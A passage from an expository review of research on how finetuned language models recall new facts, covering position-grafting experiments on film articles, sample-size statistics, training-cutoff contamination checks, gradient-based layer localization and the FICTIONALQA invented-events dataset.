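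Much of the failure comes from which rows the model read. At the last token of every training prompt, it read only rows that training had changed, but at the last token of the questions it read none of them. An ordinary transformer is less rigid because its weights respond to similar vectors, not just to exact token sequences. But it too can retrieve a new fact only if the prompt produces a vector that the changed weights respond to.

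## The test on Wikipedia articles

To test whether their results depend on templates, Nief and colleagues finetuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, and on five language-model rephrasings of each article. They then repeated the position grafts, using finetuned weights at some tokens of the prompt and pretrained weights at the others.

The pattern was the same as with templates, but weaker. Using the finetuned weights at both the first entity and the last token nearly restored the finetuned model's accuracy. Using them at only one of these positions restored some of it, but less than with templates. Using them everywhere except these two positions gave no better accuracy than the pretrained model.

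We would expect single positions to be weaker here, given the differences between articles and templates, and this weakness implies that a larger share of the recalled facts needs both positions. Nief and colleagues give the accuracies for this run only in a chart, so we can compare only the direction of the difference from templates. "Nearly restored" also means close to the finetuned model's own accuracy, which may have been lower than the 100% it reached on templates.

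Lighter training, rather than natural text, may explain most of the weakening. Single positions also became less effective in the milder finetuning run, which used the same film sentences, and the Wikipedia run probably gave the model less training on each pair as well as more varied sentences.

### What twenty films can show

Nief and colleagues do not state how many test prompts they used. If there was one per film, each accuracy is a count out of twenty. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates compatible with such a count. For an observed share p̂ of n prompts, its limits are

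$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Ten correct answers out of twenty give an interval of about 30% to 70%, whereas 500 out of 1,000, the scale of the templated test, would give 47% to 53%. Even a score of zero out of twenty is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. A weak third route, through the words between the name and the last token, could therefore exist for natural text without showing up in this test.

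Comparisons between grafts are somewhat more precise because each graft runs on the same prompts. If grafting the second position raised the score from 10 to 15, with five facts gained and none lost, the result would still be inconclusive, because all five changes would go the same way in about 6% of experiments even if gains and losses were equally likely. A rise from 5 to 18 would be clear. The sample can reveal a big advantage for the two positions together, but it is too small to measure how much each one contributes. Using several prompts per film would help only partly, since a model that has learned a film's cast well will tend to answer all of them correctly.

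Because the single positions were weak, Nief and colleagues reported top-50 accuracy as well as top-5. The wider measure can pick up a co-star whose name ranks below many common words, but with so few films it can also reward a model that has learned no pairs at all. On the templated data, finetuned weights at Gemma's last token seemed to promote the same unusual names after different actors. Suppose that they produced exactly the same ranking whoever the prompt mentioned, and that the co-stars' names began with n different tokens. The accuracy could then be at most

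$$\text{Acc}_k \le \frac{k}{n}$$

With twenty films, this limit is 25% for top-5 accuracy and 100% for top-50, because all twenty names would fit among the fifty most probable tokens. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the articles also name directors, writers and characters, who could take some of those fifty places. Still, a high top-50 score at the last token would be weak evidence of recall. Ranking each correct co-star against the other nineteen would be a better test, since a model that guesses would be right only 5% of the time.

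The choice of model also limits the result. GPT-2 XL relied more on enrichment than Gemma did in the templated experiments, and we don't know whether it would still use enrichment with Wikipedia articles in place of templated text.

### Rephrasings, cast order and the film's title

Of the 120 documents, 100 are rephrasings. They may be why the model could recall the facts at all, since Ovadia and colleagues found that training on articles alone barely improved similar models' accuracy. But they also make the training text less natural. A rephrasing that names the lead and the co-star in one sentence would resemble both the templates and the test prompt.

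Some of the original articles may not have been in the training set. Nief and colleagues generally used 80% of the examples for training and 20% for validation. If they split the 120 documents at random in the same way, about four of the twenty original articles would have been in the validation set, and the model would have learned about those films only from rephrasings. An experimenter could vary the number of rephrasings per article to find out how much of the pattern comes from the original prose, but a model trained on very few rephrasings may not recall enough facts to show where recall happens.

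Nief and colleagues also list the order of entities as a possible confound. An article, unlike the templates, can mention two actors in one order in the cast list and in the opposite order in the plot summary, so the model may be trained on some pairs in both orders and on others in only one. The reversal curse would then make some facts harder to recall for reasons unrelated to enrichment or the recall pathway.

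Cast lists are a further difficulty. The model can learn to predict the fourth actor from the first three, but the prompt gives only the lead. The facts that the finetuned model can recall are therefore probably those in which the co-star's name directly follows the lead's, similar to the arrangement in the templates.

Articles also emphasize the film's title more than the templates do, because each article is about the film. If a prompt names only an actor, the model can't use the title, so it will seem never to have learned facts that it linked mainly to the title.

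All twenty articles are about films. A new film's cast is unusual among new facts because it doesn't replace an older fact. When a country gets a new head of government, the model has to give the new name instead of the one it learned earlier. Nief and colleagues imitated this kind of replacement in the templated experiments by shuffling the casts of real films, but they didn't test it with articles.

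### Checking what the model had already read

Choosing films that came out after the model's release leaves a gap between the training cutoff and the films, since a model is released some time after its cutoff. The training data could still include earlier reports of the casting, as Nief and colleagues acknowledge. The pretrained model may also associate two actors with each other without any training data about the new film, since a sequel often brings back the stars of the first one. The model could then give the right name by a heuristic, which Saynova and colleagues showed can be mistaken for recall.

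The simplest check is to ask the pretrained model for each film's co-star and leave out the films it gets right. This removes facts the model can recall, but not facts it has stored and fails to produce. Calderon and colleagues found many such facts in much larger models, and Palit and colleagues saw a pretrained model recover some old facts while they finetuned it on unrelated ones. Finetuning on film articles could likewise help Gemma produce a name it had read in a casting announcement. The graft would then show where the model regained access to an old fact, and we would mistake this for recall of a new one. We could measure how often this happens by finetuning a comparison model on articles about other films.

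*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff that a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which it defines separately for each resource in the training data, such as Wikipedia. It estimates the effective cutoff by testing the model on successive dated versions of the resource, without needing access to the training data. The effective cutoffs often differed drastically from the reported ones. Because the effective cutoff is specific to a resource, the film test can infer little from a model's Wikipedia cutoff about the newspapers in its training data, where casting news might appear first.

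Another method is to ask about dated events and look for the point where the answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* (2025) applies it to a range of models. Grok-4 scored about 1.7 on the benchmark's faithfulness measure for events from the beginning of 2021 to late 2024. For later events, its score dropped and it refused far more often. Developers train some models to decline questions about events after a declared cutoff, so refusals alone would not show that the training data stop there. Grok-4's drop in faithfulness coincided with the rise in refusals, and *LLMLagBench* puts its earliest probable cutoff in late 2024.

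Both methods estimate a boundary from many documents or events, whereas the film test depends on twenty particular casts. One early report about a film is enough to make that film unusable as a test, even if the estimated boundary is correct. Where the training data are open, an experimenter can search them for the title and the two names. Nief and colleagues list Pythia's training data as known and Gemma's as unknown, so they could have run this check for one of their four models, but not for the one they used in the film test.

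A developer can also set the cutoff by training a model only on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces language models trained only on Polish text from before 1918, describes an English series of this kind called TiMaGPT. It consists of twelve models, each trained from scratch on reconstructed Wikipedia revisions and news published before a cutoff year between 2011 and 2022. If the dates on the documents are right, a film announced after a model's cutoff year can't have been in its training data. The models can only continue a text, which wouldn't matter for grafting because it needs only the next token. However, they are only as large as the smallest GPT-2, and a model that small may recall facts differently from Gemma.

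### Gradients on new and changed facts

*Gradient Localization Improves Lifelong Pretraining of Language Models* (Fernandez, Bisk and Strubell, 2024) looked for the location of time-sensitive knowledge in models updated with real text before Nief and colleagues did. It used many more articles and covered both new entities and changed facts, but its method identifies only layers, not token positions.

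Fernandez and colleagues took their test data from two collections of sentences with a missing phrase. Dynamic TempLAMA contains facts that change over time. For example, the correct way to complete "Joe Biden holds the position of" was President-elect in 2020 and President in 2021. Entity Cloze By Date contains sentences about entities that first appeared after a given date. One sentence describes Hurricane Grace entering the Caribbean in August 2021, and the missing phrase is the area where the authorities issued a storm watch, the entire coast of Haiti. This collection also includes sentences about older, popular entities, which they used to measure forgetting.

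The researchers first trained two GPT-2 models, with 110 and 770 million parameters, on a complete Wikipedia snapshot from January 2019. They then trained the models on the new and edited text of each following year. The first year's set contained about 364,000 articles and 268 million tokens, and the researchers made one pass through it in training.

To choose layers, Fernandez and colleagues gave the model the text before the missing phrase and computed the gradient of the loss on that phrase. They took its length separately for the attention and the feedforward weights of each layer l, and divided it by the corresponding length for ordinary text:

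$$r_l = \frac{\lVert \nabla_l\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{phrase}} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_l\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} \rVert}$$

In both GPT-2 models, this ratio was between 4 and 15 in every layer. It was highest in the early and middle layers, and higher for attention than for feedforward networks. In GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the ratio rose in the first and last layers for new entities and in the middle layers for changed facts. If this difference holds generally, the layers that matter for a prompt about a new film could depend on whether the prompt names the film, which is new to the model, or the actor, who was already in its training data.

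The size of the ratio means less than its variation between layers. The gradient for the missing phrase is averaged over a few tokens, while the gradient for ordinary text is averaged over a full sequence. If every token contributed an independent gradient of the same size, the size of the average would shrink with the square root of the number of tokens. A 4-token phrase would then have a gradient ten times as large as that of a 400-token sequence, even if the phrase contained nothing special. This effect would raise the ratio equally in all layers, so it can't explain the peaks.

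Fernandez and colleagues then tested whether concentrating training on the layers with high ratios helps. In one version, they froze every group of weights whose ratio was below the average. In the other, they gave each layer a learning rate proportional to its ratio. The results below are the perplexity of the missing phrase (lower is better) for the first version after training on the 2020 edits.

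| Model and training | Older entities | New entities | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 110M, before the 2020 edits | 55.26 | 62.59 | 80.51 |
| GPT-2 110M, all layers trained | 64.13 | 72.42 | 83.39 |
| GPT-2 110M, low-ratio layers frozen | 57.75 | 65.08 | 74.55 |
| GPT-2 770M, before the 2020 edits | 30.90 | 41.39 | 62.99 |
| GPT-2 770M, all layers trained | 34.79 | 43.97 | 56.72 |
| GPT-2 770M, low-ratio layers frozen | 34.13 | 44.20 | 55.19 |

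Freezing low-ratio layers gave the smaller model better results in every column than training all layers did. In the larger model the gains were small, and the result for new entities was slightly worse. Neither model improved on its starting point for new entities, so for 2020 the method mostly limited the damage from further training. After the 2021 edits, the smaller model improved from 66.16 to 63.55. Combining the method with other ways of preventing forgetting gave mixed results. When Fernandez and colleagues added it to LoRA, the smaller model got better at changed facts for 2020 but worse at both kinds of entity.

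These results don't establish that the chosen layers are special. Freezing part of a network can reduce forgetting because fewer weights change, and the baselines don't include a model with the same number of other layers frozen. Fernandez and colleagues also point out that lower perplexity on these sentences may not carry over to practical tasks.

Even a perfectly measured gradient would not prove that a model uses a layer to recall a fact. Consider a network with only two weights, in which the output is

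$$y = w_2\, w_1\, x$$

With x = 1, w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10, the output is 1. Setting either weight to zero makes the output zero, so both are equally necessary. But the gradient of the output is 10 for w₁ and 0.1 for w₂, a hundredfold difference. The gradient measures how much a small change to a weight would alter the output, which depends on the values of the other weights as well as on what the weight itself contributes.

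Another difference is that Fernandez and colleagues measured which weights would reduce the error on a phrase if training changed them, whereas a graft tests the weights that training has already changed. The optimiser, Adam, also rescales the gradients before updating the weights. A layer's gradient sums contributions from all positions in the text, so a high value in an early layer could come from the entity's name, the words for the relation or the last token before the answer. The gradient results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the two positions that Nief and colleagues found.

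### Invented events in web-like documents

Films with invented casts differ from real Wikipedia articles both in the style of the text and in whether the model could already have known the facts. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, built a dataset that falls between them, with documents that read like ordinary web pages but describe invented events. Researchers can therefore use it to test what happens with more natural text when the model can't have learned the facts from earlier reports.

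To make the dataset, GPT-4o first sketched 100 events, then expanded each sketch into a structured outline with details such as people and places. It turned each outline into documents in five styles, including news articles, encyclopedia entries and blog posts, and then wrote questions about them. In one event, an organisation tests the Ring of Silence Protocol at Lake Ypsilon, and one question is where the first test took place. Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept only the questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the document and made them multiple-choice, with four options each.

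They finetuned Llama and Gemma models on the documents without the questions. In each batch, 5% of the samples were invented and the rest came from ordinary web text. When they raised the share to 50% or 100%, the models memorised the documents word for word and never improved on other documents. At 5%, accuracy on the questions rose during training, and it rose more in larger models. Training on the web text alone did not raise accuracy.

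The structured outlines led to the least improvement, even though the models memorised them almost perfectly and the outlines state the facts more plainly than the documents. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model needs varied texts about the same facts. The comparison is imperfect because there were far fewer outlines than documents, so the models trained on each outline more times.

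As a control, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the documents covering two thirds of the events, then asked it questions about all the events.

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| events in the training documents | 31.91% (633 of 1,984) | 45.31% (899 of 1,984) | 13.4 points |
| events left out of training | 30.51% (321 of 1,052) | 43.44% (457 of 1,052) | 12.9 points |

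The model improved almost as much on events it had not been trained on. The two gains differ by about half a point, well within the sampling error. Without the second row, we would probably have taken the whole 13.4 points for recall of new facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned general features of the invented texts, which also helped it choose among the options for other events. They acknowledge that the small extra gain on the trained events could reflect knowledge of particular facts, but their experiments don't prove it.

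Some of this transfer may come from flaws that Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe in their questions. They generated the answer options automatically after writing the questions, and many wrong options were easy to rule out. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, including one that asked who had discovered a phenomenon at a waterfall. The model had initially chosen this phrase in about a quarter of the trained-event questions that it learned to answer. With those cases excluded, the model learned 21.0% of the questions it had initially got wrong about trained events and 19.1% of those about the other events, so this flaw explains only part of the transfer.

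Other questions had several defensible answers. One list of answers contained both "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity", and only the first counted as correct. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found it hard to get enough variety from GPT-4o, which produced many duplicate questions. The documents about different events may overlap more than intended. The researchers looked for shared names and words that might explain why the finetuned model improved on particular questions about events it hadn't been trained on, but found no unusual overlap.

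Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem for co-stars, because a model that has learned what a typical answer looks like can eliminate options without knowing the fact. It can't do this when a prompt asks for a name without listing options. But with only twenty films and top-50 accuracy, a general tendency to produce names from the articles could have a similar effect, and as with the templates, this can't be detected by comparing the model with its pretrained version.
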